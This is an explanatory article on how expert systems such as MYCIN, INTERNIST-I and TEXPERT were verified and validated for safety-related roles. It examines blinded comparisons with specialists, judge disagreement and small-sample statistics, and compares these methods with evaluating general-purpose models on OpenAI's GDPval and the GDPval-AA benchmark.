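# How expert systems were validated for safety roles, and what that teaches about testing general AI models

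## What expert systems were and how they were validated

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice or diagnoses in one narrow field, usually by applying if-then rules that its builders collect from specialists. Universities, companies and government agencies built many of them between the 1970s and the 1990s. MYCIN, from Stanford University, recommended drugs for serious infections. XCON configured VAX computers for the manufacturer Digital, and ExperTAX gave corporate tax advice at the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand. Builders designed some expert systems for medicine, spaceflight and nuclear power, where bad advice can injure people, so they had to find ways to show that the advice was good enough to rely on. Engineers who test general-purpose models (trained AI models, such as large language models, that people use for an open-ended range of tasks) now face much the same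 problem, although these models work very differently from expert systems.

The field also called expert systems "knowledge-based systems". O'Keefe and Preece preferred this name in *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, partly because much of the knowledge in many such programs does not come from an expert. Their first condition for using the name is that the developer can identify some text or objects as the knowledge, separate from any reasoning procedures.

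### From specialist to rule

An expert system's rules and facts are stored in its knowledge base. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) gives an example of a rule from car repair: if the car will not start and the lights are dim, then check the battery. A separate program, the inference engine, applies such rules to a case. When the user types in that the car will not start, the engine finds a rule whose "if" part includes that fact, prompts the user about the lights and, if they are dim, adds "check the battery" to its conclusions. In a larger system, one rule's conclusion can satisfy the "if" part of another, so the engine builds a chain of rules from the symptoms to the advice. Many developers bought a ready-made engine, or shell, and supplied only the rules. They normally assumed that the engine worked, but O'Keefe and O'Leary wanted them to test it for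 critical applications.

Getting the rules was harder. A knowledge engineer, the person who writes the knowledge base, interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on a few cases and went back with more questions. Knowledge can be lost at each step. The specialist's account may differ from what they know, and the program may differ from both. Some systems attach numerical weights to their rules to express uncertainty. O'Leary calculated that even a small loss of knowledge can leave these weights considerably out of line with the evidence.

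The first difficulty is getting an accurate account of what the specialists know. Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert, in *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, cite a "knowledge engineering paradox", in which the more competent people become in a field, the less able they are to describe the knowledge they use. Experts often do not solve a problem the way they think they do. Many developers wanted the expert to write the program, but that does not avoid the paradox.

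Other errors are more mundane. Winn, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2005), in *Expert Systems*, checked TEXPERT, a program that a team at West Virginia University built to warn designers of hazardous-waste machinery about dangers to workers. When a user answered that an attachment had no loads assigned to it, one rule produced a warning that the machine might tip over if overloaded. The consultation should have ended there, because there is no such danger without a load. The most common errors they found were typing errors, such as an instruction to remove bystanders from the "are" (area) of operation.

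Rules that are each sensible can also produce errors when combined. O'Keefe and O'Leary expected more trouble from missing rules and unforeseen interactions than from any single rule. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter on the lessons of MYCIN, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) warned that adding knowledge to fix one weakness could make the program do worse on cases it used to handle well. Their remedy was to keep a library of old cases and rerun them after each change.

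### The vocabulary of testing

A fault is a mistake inside the system, such as TEXPERT's tipping rule, and a failure is the wrong behaviour it causes, such as the needless warning on the screen. A fault can remain in a knowledge base for years without causing a failure if no case triggers the faulty rule. Testers therefore care about coverage, the share of a system's rules, or of the situations it may meet, that their test cases exercise. O'Keefe and O'Leary consider coverage more important than the number of test cases.

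Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users actually need. Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's summary that verification is building the system right and validation is building the right system. Verifying an expert system largely meant searching for anomalies, which are suspicious patterns such as two rules that draw contradictory conclusions from the same facts. A program can find these without running any cases. Validation usually needs cases, and it needs a reference standard to compare the system's answers with. The reference standard is the answer that counts as correct, and many authors call it the gold standard.

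A score against the reference standard is hard to interpret without knowing which cases were tested. *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) gives the example of a program that predicts which firms will go bankrupt. Roughly 95 to 98 percent of firms survive any given year, so a program that always answered "will survive" would be right at least 95 percent of the time but would never identify a failing firm. O'Keefe and O'Leary therefore call bare figures such as "90% correct" meaningless and consider the consequences of each kind of mistake instead. The builder's risk is that a sound system will be rejected, which wastes time and money, while the user's risk is that an unsound one will be accepted, which can lead to deaths. A high user's risk was tolerable with XCON because the people who had previously done the job did it rather poorly. For medical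 systems, O'Keefe and O'Leary wanted the user's risk to be virtually zero, but they admitted that this is very difficult to show.

### Problems with no agreed answer

Developers used expert systems mainly for problems that call for judgement, where it is unclear what standard to judge the answers by. Buchanan and Shortliffe considered two standards: what eventually turns out to be true, and what a human expert concludes from the same information the program had. They rejected the first for MYCIN. If the program recommended drugs against four plausible bacteria and the laboratory then isolated a fifth, rare one that no specialist expected, it would be unclear in what sense the advice was wrong. The patient's survival would not settle the matter either, since some patients die under the best treatment and others recover under bad treatment. Buchanan and Shortliffe therefore judged MYCIN by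 its agreement with specialists, and accepted that its advice would count as correct even when it and the specialists were both mistaken.

Specialists' decisions are an imperfect standard for judging an expert system, though, because they can be wrong. O'Keefe and O'Leary wrote the 1993 survey, and one of them had worked on a personnel selection program whose validation turned up several cases where the earlier human decision was wrong. An expert's decision can also help bring about the outcome. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a bank that expects a company to do badly and withdraws its support, which contributes to the poor result and makes the bank's forecast look correct.

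A vague problem also leads to a vague specification. Preece gives the example of a program that plans how to load vehicles. Its minimum requirement, a statement of what the system must never do, is that it never produces a load so unbalanced that it endangers the operators. Its desired requirement might be that at least 90 percent of its plans come within 15 percent of the optimum, but the optimum may be very hard to determine. This helps with safety, because the requirement that protects people is the easier of the two to write down.

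O'Keefe and O'Leary argued that expert systems were hard to validate because they are both software, which can have bugs, and models of human reasoning, which will never be perfect even if the software is. Lydiard's *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation* attributes many of the difficulties to the systems' complexity and the way they were developed. The most concrete evidence comes from Kelley and colleagues, who examined 50 distinct software-testing requirements of NASA's planned Space Station Freedom. They judged that 27 applied to expert systems just as they did to other software, seven more could apply with existing processes, and 16 were uniquely difficult or impossible to satisfy. But nine of those 16 were hard because they assumed a conventional step-by-step project or a detailed set of written requirements, which expert system teams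 tended not to have, so a good part of the problem lay in how people ran the projects, as Lydiard argued.

### Nine stages, and how far systems got

Buchanan and Shortliffe thought of validation as something that happens in stages while a system grows. Their sequence, which goes back to a discussion by Shortliffe and Davis in 1975, runs as follows:

1. Design, including a statement of the long-range goals.
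2. A first prototype, to show that the approach is feasible.
3. Refinement, in which developers try informal test cases and collect comments from the expert and from users.
4. A structured test of performance, meaning the quality of the advice.
5. A structured test of whether the intended users accept the system.
6. A long period of service in a trial setting.
7. Follow-up studies of its usefulness on a large scale.
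8. Changes that let the program run in many places.
9. General release, with a plan for keeping the knowledge base current.

The order lets developers rule out explanations one at a time. If a program gives good advice at stage 4 and users still reject it at stage 5, the cause must be something other than the advice, such as the wording of the program's questions or the terminal it runs on. A program that does badly at stage 4 goes back to stage 3. Buchanan and Shortliffe also wanted builders to say at stage 1 how they would measure success, and observed that many ignored this question.

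In 1984, by their account, many systems went no further than stage 3 of this list. Only a few had reached stage 4, chiefly MYCIN and PROSPECTOR (a program from the research institute SRI International), and essentially none had undergone a formal test at stage 5. The lack of stage 5 tests mattered. O'Keefe and Preece later reported that systems that forced a way of deciding on their users often failed because the users looked for ways around them.

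### What developers did in practice

O'Leary surveyed developers of business expert systems in 1991, and later authors disagree about what he found. According to Preece, the most common validation technique was inspection, in which a specialist proofreads the knowledge base, and Preece considered it arguably the least reliable. But a later paper by O'Keefe and O'Leary cites the same survey as evidence that test cases were the dominant method. Both accounts may be right, because O'Keefe and O'Leary were writing about "systematic validation", which may not have included an expert's read-through. They also report from the survey that validation generally received a significantly smaller share of the budget than developers had planned.

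Kelley and colleagues at IBM and NASA found both practices in wide use. They heard from 70 people, nearly all of them developers and most of them in aerospace.

| Reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Ran functional tests (cases drawn from what the system should do) | 66% |
| Had the specialist check the knowledge base | 59% |
| Ran structural tests (cases meant to exercise the rules themselves) | 44% |
| Had no documented requirements | 52% |
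| Named test coverage as a problem | 63% |
| Judged the system less accurate than the expert | 62% |

The 52 percent figure is the most damaging, because without written requirements there is nothing to verify a system against. The 44 percent figure makes the testing look better than it was. In follow-up interviews, many developers said they had never measured their coverage, and that they generally tested each rule in isolation, which misses interactions between rules. Before the systems were built, 79 percent had expected the program to be at least as accurate as the expert. Despite the shortfall, 96 percent of those who gave an opinion thought their system was at least as reliable as ordinary software. These are mostly developers' estimates of their own work, and users gave lower estimates of accuracy.

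The same group then went to help individual projects. *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, by French, Culbert and Hamilton, describes flight controllers at NASA who in most cases were the expert, developer and user of a program at once. They skipped inspections as too expensive, so they did not do even the proof-reading that Preece took to be the most common method. They treated requirements as "more of an enemy than a friend". One of their programs, the Bus Loss Smart System, watched for electrical faults aboard the Space Shuttle orbiter and advised the controller on them. Its developers ran it on simulated missions and about ten special cases, and considered the testing done once it passed all the special cases. French and colleagues got as far as draft requirements and a draft design with this team, but their engagement ended before formal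 testing began.

In 2005, Winn and colleagues were still complaining that many safety-related expert systems had not been properly verified and validated. This was a judgement rather than a count, since their article examines only one program, TEXPERT, but it fits the NASA survey. They wanted buyers to insist on testing by people independent of the developer, because a worker told by a program to close a particular valve in an emergency may have no way of judging the advice. They tested TEXPERT by running it on the components of a remote-controlled machine that cleans waste-tank pits at the Hanford site in Washington State, then comparing its warnings with a hazard sheet that a separate team had prepared for the same machine. *Validation of knowledge-based systems* (2015) describes a drastic reduction in research on such methods over the preceding decade.

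### The contrast with general-purpose models

An expert system covered a limited field, and a specialist could read its knowledge base. O'Keefe and O'Leary defined the aim of validation as showing that a system performs within an acceptable range on a "prescribed input domain", the set of inputs it is supposed to handle. Nobody can prescribe that domain for a general-purpose model, because its users may ask it almost anything. Such a model also has no list of rules to proofread. Its developers train it on large amounts of data, and what it learns is stored in billions of numerical weights, which researchers can so far interpret only in part. Testers therefore depend mostly on behavioural evaluation, in which they choose inputs and judge how the model responds.

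## MYCIN and the blinded comparison with specialists

MYCIN's builders at Stanford formally tested its advice three times in the 1970s. In the first two tests, the judges knew they were rating a computer program. In the third, on meningitis, the judges did not know who or what had produced each answer, and MYCIN scored higher than all nine human prescribers. This technique, called blinding, is still the usual way to compare a machine with people. OpenAI used it in 2025 to compare general-purpose models with professionals.

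A severe infection often needs treatment a day or two before the laboratory can identify its cause. The doctor has to work out which organisms are likely and choose drugs that work against each of them. MYCIN did this with about 450 rules and 1,000 other facts, choosing from a list of 120 organisms, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the 1984 book on the project. Because several prescriptions may be reasonable for the same patient, all three tests relied mainly on specialists' opinions.

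### Two tests in which the judges knew

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through MYCIN, revising the rules whenever they found a problem. The doctors on the project were increasingly impressed, but the group did not want to rely on their praise, so Shortliffe designed a formal test for his 1974 dissertation. Five faculty members and fellows in infectious diseases at Stanford reviewed 15 cases. Each ran the first case through the program in person to get a feel for it, then read printouts of MYCIN's questions and advice for the other 14. They rated MYCIN's decisions about whether the patient needed treatment, which organisms in the cultures mattered, what those organisms were and which drugs to give. MYCIN's approval rating was just under 75 percent.

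*The Problem of Evaluation* acknowledges weaknesses in this design. The judges complained that a typescript gave them no feel for the patient. They all worked where the program had been built, but prescribing habits and bacterial resistance to drugs vary by region. There was also evidence that the judges held a program to a stricter standard than a human consultant. The most serious gap was that nobody knew what score to hope for. An approval rating of 75 percent seemed low for an expert, but the team had never given an expert the same test.

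The second test, in the mid-1970s, used 15 more bacteremia patients and fixed some of these problems. Half of the ten judges came from outside Stanford, and all of them received copies of the patients' charts instead of typescripts. The team also paid them a small fee, but some still took more than a year to return their forms. The judges still knew they were rating a computer. One objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", and that a doctor would have to see the patient to judge. But the same objection would apply to any doctor who worked from the chart alone, and a judge who thought a doctor had written the advice might never have raised it.

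The team had improved the bacteremia rules considerably between the two tests, but approval was still about 75 percent. The program may have been no better than before, or 75 percent may have been about the most anyone could get from a panel of specialists. Neither test could show which explanation was right, because neither included a human prescriber. The team had decided that a majority of experts should approve MYCIN's advice in at least 90 percent of cases before any hospital used it, but they had no evidence that a good specialist could reach that figure.

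### The meningitis study

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems by mixing MYCIN's prescriptions with those of people. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten patients from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The cases had to be difficult and varied, with one to three cases of viral meningitis and at least one each of tuberculous, fungal and bacterial meningitis. The team summarised each case up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries without changing the program.

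Eight people at Stanford then prescribed from the same summaries. Five were faculty specialists in infectious diseases, and the others were a research fellow in the field, a resident (a hospital doctor still in training) and a medical student. They could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The tenth prescription for each case was the treatment the county hospital had given.

The judges were eight specialists from other institutions who had published clinical reports on managing meningitis. For each case, they received the summary and the ten prescriptions, in random order and in a standard format. They were asked to write down their own treatment first, then mark each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Nobody told them that one of the prescribers was a program. The eight judges each rated 100 prescriptions, for a total of 800 ratings.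 The table below counts a prescription as "acceptable" if the judge marked it as either equivalent or an acceptable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases accepted by a majority of judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
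| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's score of 65 percent is 52 ratings out of 80. Some retellings give the score as "65 of 80", which mistakes the percentage for the count and would be 81 percent. The five faculty members averaged 55.5 percent. A majority of the judges accepted MYCIN's choice in seven of the ten cases, compared with an average of 4.4 cases for the faculty members, but a majority also accepted the treatment the patients actually received in seven cases.

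In all three cases that MYCIN lost, it prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the judges wanted two drugs. In one case the judges split four to four, which did not count as a majority. Penicillin would have worked against the organism in all three, so the disagreement was about how much to hedge before the laboratory results came in.

The last column judges the prescriptions against the organism that the laboratory eventually identified. Five of the seven misses came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis, in which some prescribers chose drugs that do not work against tuberculosis and others chose none. This standard ranks the doctors quite differently from the ratings, in which Faculty 5 came ninth despite never missing a treatable organism, and Faculty 1, who missed one, came second. The county hospital's doctors also missed nothing, but they did so by prescribing broadly.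 They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed only one drug or none. Counting misses would reward that habit even though extra drugs bring extra side effects, which is one reason Yu and colleagues also relied on the specialists' opinions.

MYCIN's own score had barely changed. A majority of experts approved its advice in about 75 percent of the bacteremia cases and 70 percent of the meningitis cases. But the team could now see that human specialists scored lower, which made the old target of 90 percent look unrealistic. The two studies are not exactly comparable, because the meningitis cases were chosen to be hard and faculty members might have done better on the bacteremia cases. *The Problem of Evaluation* says that faculty members received "at best a 70-80% rating", which is higher than any faculty score in the published table.

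### How much of the lead was chance

Yu and colleagues reported one significance test, an F test, which compares the differences between the prescribers' average scores with the scatter of the judges' scores for each prescriber. The result (F = 3.29, p < 0.01) means that differences this large would be rare if all ten prescribers were equally good. But one bad prescriber can produce such a result, and the student received less than half as many acceptable ratings as MYCIN. The test therefore does not show that MYCIN was better than the faculty.

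Yu and colleagues also planned a follow-up test, Tukey's, to find which pairs of prescribers differed, but their article gives no result from it. The published figures imply that two prescribers had to be about 22 ratings apart, out of 80, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. By that threshold, MYCIN's lead of 28 ratings over the student was significant, but its leads of 18 over the lowest-rated faculty member and two over the highest-rated were not. If the student is left out and the scatter among the judges stays the same, the F statistic falls to about 1.6, below the roughly 2.1 needed for significance.

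These results cover only ten cases, too few to show much about how MYCIN would have done on other meningitis patients. If a program wins majority approval in seven cases out of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 35 to 93 percent. For a faculty member with five out of ten, it runs from about 19 to 81 percent. Having 80 ratings does not solve this, because they are eight evaluators' opinions of the same ten patients. The absence of missed organisms is also weak evidence, because a program that missed one case in four would still get through ten cases without a miss about 6 percent of the time.

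Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the main limitation. They attributed it to the time each judge needed to study ten complicated patients and rate 100 prescriptions. They thought ten deliberately varied cases would test more of the program than ten consecutive admissions. That is probably true, but scores on cases chosen this way do not estimate how the program would do on a hospital's ordinary patients. Yu and colleagues added that MYCIN had done well on several hundred other cases, but they gave no figures.

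Clancey and Cooper, two of MYCIN's developers, varied the numerical weights on its rules over a wide range, and its decisions on the meningitis cases hardly changed. The team concluded that the content of the rules mattered more than the weights.

*Major Lessons from This Work* claims only that the outside experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with the Stanford specialists. This is true of these ten cases. But a study this small can easily miss a real difference, so to show that MYCIN was as good as the specialists in general, the team would have needed enough cases to rule out a gap that mattered to patients.

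### How much the judges disagreed

Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, went back over the 800 ratings in 1979 and wrote an internal memo, which *The Problem of Evaluation* draws on at length. Letsinger first checked whether each judge was consistent. In 15 ratings, judges had rejected prescriptions identical to their own. In another 22, judges had given different marks to identical prescriptions for the same patient. These 37 inconsistent ratings were 4.6 percent of the total. The likely cause was a flaw in the form. The team had asked the judges to rate the choice of drugs and comment separately on the doses, but some judges apparently let the dose affect their rating of the drugs.

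Disagreement between judges was a much larger problem. Letsinger treated each prescriber's answer to each case as one "judgement situation", 100 in all. In 53 of them, between three and five of the eight judges approved, so there was no two-thirds majority either way. On average, a pair of judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59.1 percent of the time.

That figure is worse than it looks, because judges who mark answers at random also agree often. The table's first column adds up to 428 acceptable ratings out of 800, or 53.5 percent. Two judges who approved prescriptions at random at that rate would both approve 28.6 percent of the time and both reject 21.6 percent, so they would agree about 50 percent of the time. The specialists agreed 59.1 percent of the time, which is less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Random judges would also have left about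 70 of the 100 situations undecided, compared with the actual 53.

Letsinger looked for a pattern that might explain the disagreement. It was spread fairly evenly over cases and prescribers, so the team could not remove it by setting aside one or two strange cases. Adjusting for strictness would not have helped either, because judges who were equally strict agreed with each other no more than the rest did (the rank correlation was 0.04). The judges showed slight signs of splitting into two schools of thought, three in one and two in the other, but these signs were too weak to account for much. The specialists disagreed about how to treat these patients. Yu and colleagues expected that more routine cases would have produced more agreement, since six of the ten patients had no organisms visible under the microscope and the choice of drugs had to rest on other signs.

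Disagreement of this kind makes it easier for a program to look as good as an expert. When judges barely agree, everyone's score drifts towards the middle, so a program that was somewhat worse than the faculty could score about the same. The judges could still tell that the student was worse, so the meningitis ratings were not pure noise. But disagreement between judges helps a tester who wants to show that a program matches the experts, which is a reason to report the level of agreement next to the scores.

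Letsinger also found a way to put the judges themselves through the test. The ten prescribers had produced only 4.2 different treatments per case on average, so a judge's own treatment usually matched one that the other seven judges had already rated. This worked for 71 of the judges' 80 treatments. Rated by their peers, the judges averaged 69.9 percent. Half of them scored higher than MYCIN, the best of the original prescribers, and the other half spread out from just below it down to eighth place. (The memo gives the prescribers' average as 58.5 percent, although the published table works out at 53.5.)

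MYCIN outscored the Stanford faculty in this study but not the best of the outside specialists. The judges may have had an unfair advantage, though. They were supposed to write down their own treatment before turning the page to see the ten prescriptions, but nothing stopped them from looking first, and the list could have reminded them of something. The study also left out the nine treatments that matched nobody else's, which other specialists may well have disliked.

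### Why hospitals never used MYCIN

The team had meant to try MYCIN on the wards but never did. They stopped work on its infectious disease rules in 1978, and the program was already retired when the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the meningitis results as *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* on 21 September 1979.

*Major Lessons from This Work* gives practical reasons why doctors did not adopt MYCIN, none of which concerns bad advice. MYCIN ran only on computers that were too expensive for hospital wards and doctors' offices. A consultation required 50 or 60 typed answers, and the number grew as the team added rules. Some of those answers were already stored on other computers in the same building, but nobody had connected those computers to MYCIN. Doctors could not enter facts they thought important until the program prompted them. MYCIN helped with only two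 kinds of infection, which did not justify this much effort, and most doctors would rather telephone a specialist.

The project also had trouble finding users and money. Doctors in a teaching hospital like Stanford's had specialists nearby and did not want the help. The doctors who might have wanted it worked elsewhere, and the team had no daily contact with them. The National Institutes of Health paid for the first three years, but after that the team could find funding only for the computer science. By 1977 the medical collaborators were leaving the project.

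The blinded study could not have revealed any of this because it measured only the quality of the advice, as Buchanan and Shortliffe intended for that stage of testing. *Major Lessons from This Work* admits that the team had been naive to expect a proven need and a good score to be enough.

The study also gave MYCIN more accurate information than it would have received from users. The computer scientist John McCarthy once told the program that a sample from a male patient was amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, and MYCIN accepted it. The study could not have exposed this fault because its ten case summaries were accurate.

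### GDPval, a blinded comparison for general-purpose models

GDPval, a test OpenAI published in 2025, has much in common with the meningitis study. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and had them turn real work from their jobs into tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law, editing and property sales. Each task includes a request, usually with files to work from, and a professional's finished work, such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. The average task takes an experienced person about seven hours.

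Other professionals in the same occupation graded 220 of these tasks. They received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work. Each model tried every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Since a comparison took more than an hour on average, scoring a single model took about 2,000 hours of professional time. The MYCIN team had also struggled to get enough of the judges' time.

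GDPval has far more cases than the MYCIN meningitis study, but its 220 tasks cover 44 occupations. That leaves five tasks per occupation, half the number of patients in the MYCIN study. A model that won all five nursing tasks could still have a true success rate in nursing as low as 48 percent. The overall average is much more certain, but it is weak evidence of how well a model does any one job, and someone who wants to use a model in a hospital needs to know how well it does the job it would be given there.

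Patwardhan and colleagues also measured coverage, using a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. The 220 graded tasks touched 208 of the database's 1,470 tasks, or 14 percent. The graded tasks left out work that depends on talking to other people, on confidential records or on unwritten knowledge of the job. Nearly all the requests spelled out what the client wanted. When the team cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to find the missing context. MYCIN's evaluation didn't test that search for context either, because someone else had already chosen which facts to include in the case summaries.

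Blinding was harder for Patwardhan and colleagues than it had been for Yu and colleagues in 1979. A prescription is a short list of drugs and doses, and Yu and colleagues left little style to recognise by putting them all into one format. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the work itself, and they acknowledge that graders may have guessed where it came from. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader with strong feelings about AI could have acted on these clues, as MYCIN's early judges seem to have done.

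The 71 percent agreement between GDPval's graders is not comparable with the 59.1 percent among MYCIN's meningitis judges. GDPval's graders could declare a tie, and the formula counts a win against a tie as half an agreement. Two graders who chose among win, tie and loss at random would score about 56 percent on this measure. Chance agreement is higher when a model is weak. If a model loses 85 percent of its comparisons and wins the rest, two graders who assigned losses and wins in those proportions without looking at the work would agree about 75 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues did find the most agreement on the weakest models. They did not correct for chance because, they argued, the standard statistics are less suited to ordered scores, although versions of those statistics exist for ordered scores. It is therefore unclear whether GDPval's graders were more reliable than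 MYCIN's.

In GDPval's first results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Counting ties this way favors the model. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 60 percent rather than 50. GDPval also had only one human answer to each task, so nobody knows how often a second professional would have beaten the first. The meningitis study had nine human prescribers, from student to faculty, which showed how much competent people differed and where the program fell among them.

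For a safety role, the most useful part of GDPval is a smaller follow-up. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks that GPT-5 had lost and asked more professionals to rate how bad the model's work was. The most common answer was that it was usable but weaker than the human's. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3 percent that were "catastrophic", which covered things like a wrong diagnosis or advice that would lead to physical harm. GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, so catastrophic failures made up a little under 2 percent of everything it produced. Another 23 percent of the ratings preferred the model's work, contrary to the original verdict. Like the count of missed organisms in the meningitis study, the follow-up measures dangerous mistakes separately from general quality. A win rate does not, because it counts a slightly clumsy report and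 a dangerous diagnosis as one loss each.

Scores against professionals rose quickly after that. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reported that December that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 percent. The website AI Prompt Packs lists 83 percent for a later model, GPT-5.4. By the second half of 2026, OpenAI had stopped featuring the human comparison in its model launches. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, list a different measure, GDPval-AA, and those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, list no GDPval score.

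The testing company Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA on the same tasks, but it compares models with each other. An AI model did the judging when the test started, which saves the 2,000 hours but again raises the question of whether the judge is biased. An automatic grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built from GPT-5 agreed with human graders 66 percent of the time and was less reliable on work by OpenAI's own stronger models. They cited earlier research showing that models tend to prefer their own answers, and recommended human experts as the main method.

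GDPval-AA reports Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the difference between two players' ratings is meaningful. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Claude Fable 5.2 was sixth with 1830. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the order at the top is as uncertain as MYCIN's lead over the faculty.

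Artificial Analysis sets the scale by fixing one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5 would win about 82 percent of comparisons with it. An earlier version of the test used professionals' work to set the scale, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Artificial Analysis (2026) moved the scale in September, so ratings from before and after the move cannot be compared. The current ratings show that models are still improving relative to one another, but not how often a nurse or a lawyer would prefer a model's work to a colleague's.

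## INTERNIST-I and testing on published hard cases

A later biopsy or autopsy often establishes which disease a patient had. Testers of a diagnostic program can therefore use that diagnosis as the reference standard, instead of relying on specialists' opinions as MYCIN's team did. Medical journals publish suitable cases, such as the clinicopathological conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In these conferences, an expert (the discussant) reasons through the record of a puzzling case before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. A team in Pittsburgh tested the expert system INTERNIST-I on them in 1982, and Microsoft later used them to test a system built on general-purpose models.

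### How INTERNIST-I ranked diseases

INTERNIST-I was meant to cover all of internal medicine, whereas MYCIN covered two kinds of infection. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Jack Myers, a physician known for diagnosing difficult cases, built INTERNIST-I at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s. Pople modelled the program on Myers's reasoning, and Myers recalled in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that "wags" had nicknamed it "Jack in the box".

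*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base that took 15 person-years to build. It profiled more than 500 diseases using about 3,550 possible findings, such as symptoms and test results. Two numbers linked each finding to a disease. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, rated how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and the frequency, from 1 to 5, rated how often patients with the disease had the finding. Each finding also had an import, from 1 to 5, which rated how important it was to explain the finding in any patient. The team used their judgement to set these numbers, after reading the medical literature and consulting experts, because the literature seldom contained real statistics.

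The user typed in which findings the patient had and did not have. The program then listed every disease that could explain at least one of the findings the patient had, and scored each disease as follows.

| Rating | Points if the disease explains a finding (by evoking strength) | Points if an expected finding is absent (by frequency) | Points if the disease leaves a finding unexplained (by import) |
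|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

For example, fever had an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4 for alcoholic hepatitis. Having a fever added only one point to that diagnosis, since so many illnesses cause fever, but not having one subtracted 15 points, since most people with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever. The program also gave a bonus to any disease that its knowledge base linked to one it had already diagnosed.

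Sick people often have several diseases at once, so the program could not just pick the disease with the highest score. It treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise, the patient might have both. Among competitors, the program chose the highest-scoring disease once it led by at least 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease. If the lead was smaller, the program asked more questions, starting with the patient's history and moving on to laboratory tests only when the cheaper questions ran out. After choosing a disease, which it could not later retract, it set aside the findings that disease explained and began again with the rest.

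INTERNIST-I chose a diagnosis only by how far its score exceeded those of competing diseases, so a disease with a poor score could still be chosen if nothing else on the program's list explained the same findings. The program could therefore misdiagnose a patient whose real disease was missing from its knowledge base.

### Nineteen cases from 1969

Miller and colleagues had already used hundreds of cases, many from the journal's conferences, to improve INTERNIST-I. For the formal test, they took cases from 1969, a year they had never used, and did not change the knowledge base during the test. They gave the program only the findings the discussant had seen.

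Miller and colleagues also left out more than half of the cases. Project members read the final diagnoses of 42 conferences and rejected every case with a major diagnosis that the knowledge base did not contain, which left 19 cases with 43 major diagnoses. They argued that the rejected cases would not have been a fair test because the program could never get them right. They counted a diagnosis as correct if the program or doctor stated it outright or put it first on an unresolved list.

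| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital's clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated outright | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, first on a list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnosis stated outright | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong diagnosis first on a list | 6 | 5 | 2 |

INTERNIST-I found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58 percent), the clinicians who had treated the patients found 28 (65 percent) and the discussants found 35 (81 percent). The clinicians' lead of three could easily be chance in a sample this small, but the discussants' lead of ten is less likely to be. The program stated the fewest diagnoses outright, 22, and was right about 77 percent of them, while the discussants stated 40 and were right about 73 percent. In four of the five cases where the program stated a wrong diagnosis outright, the discussant had also made a wrong diagnosis.

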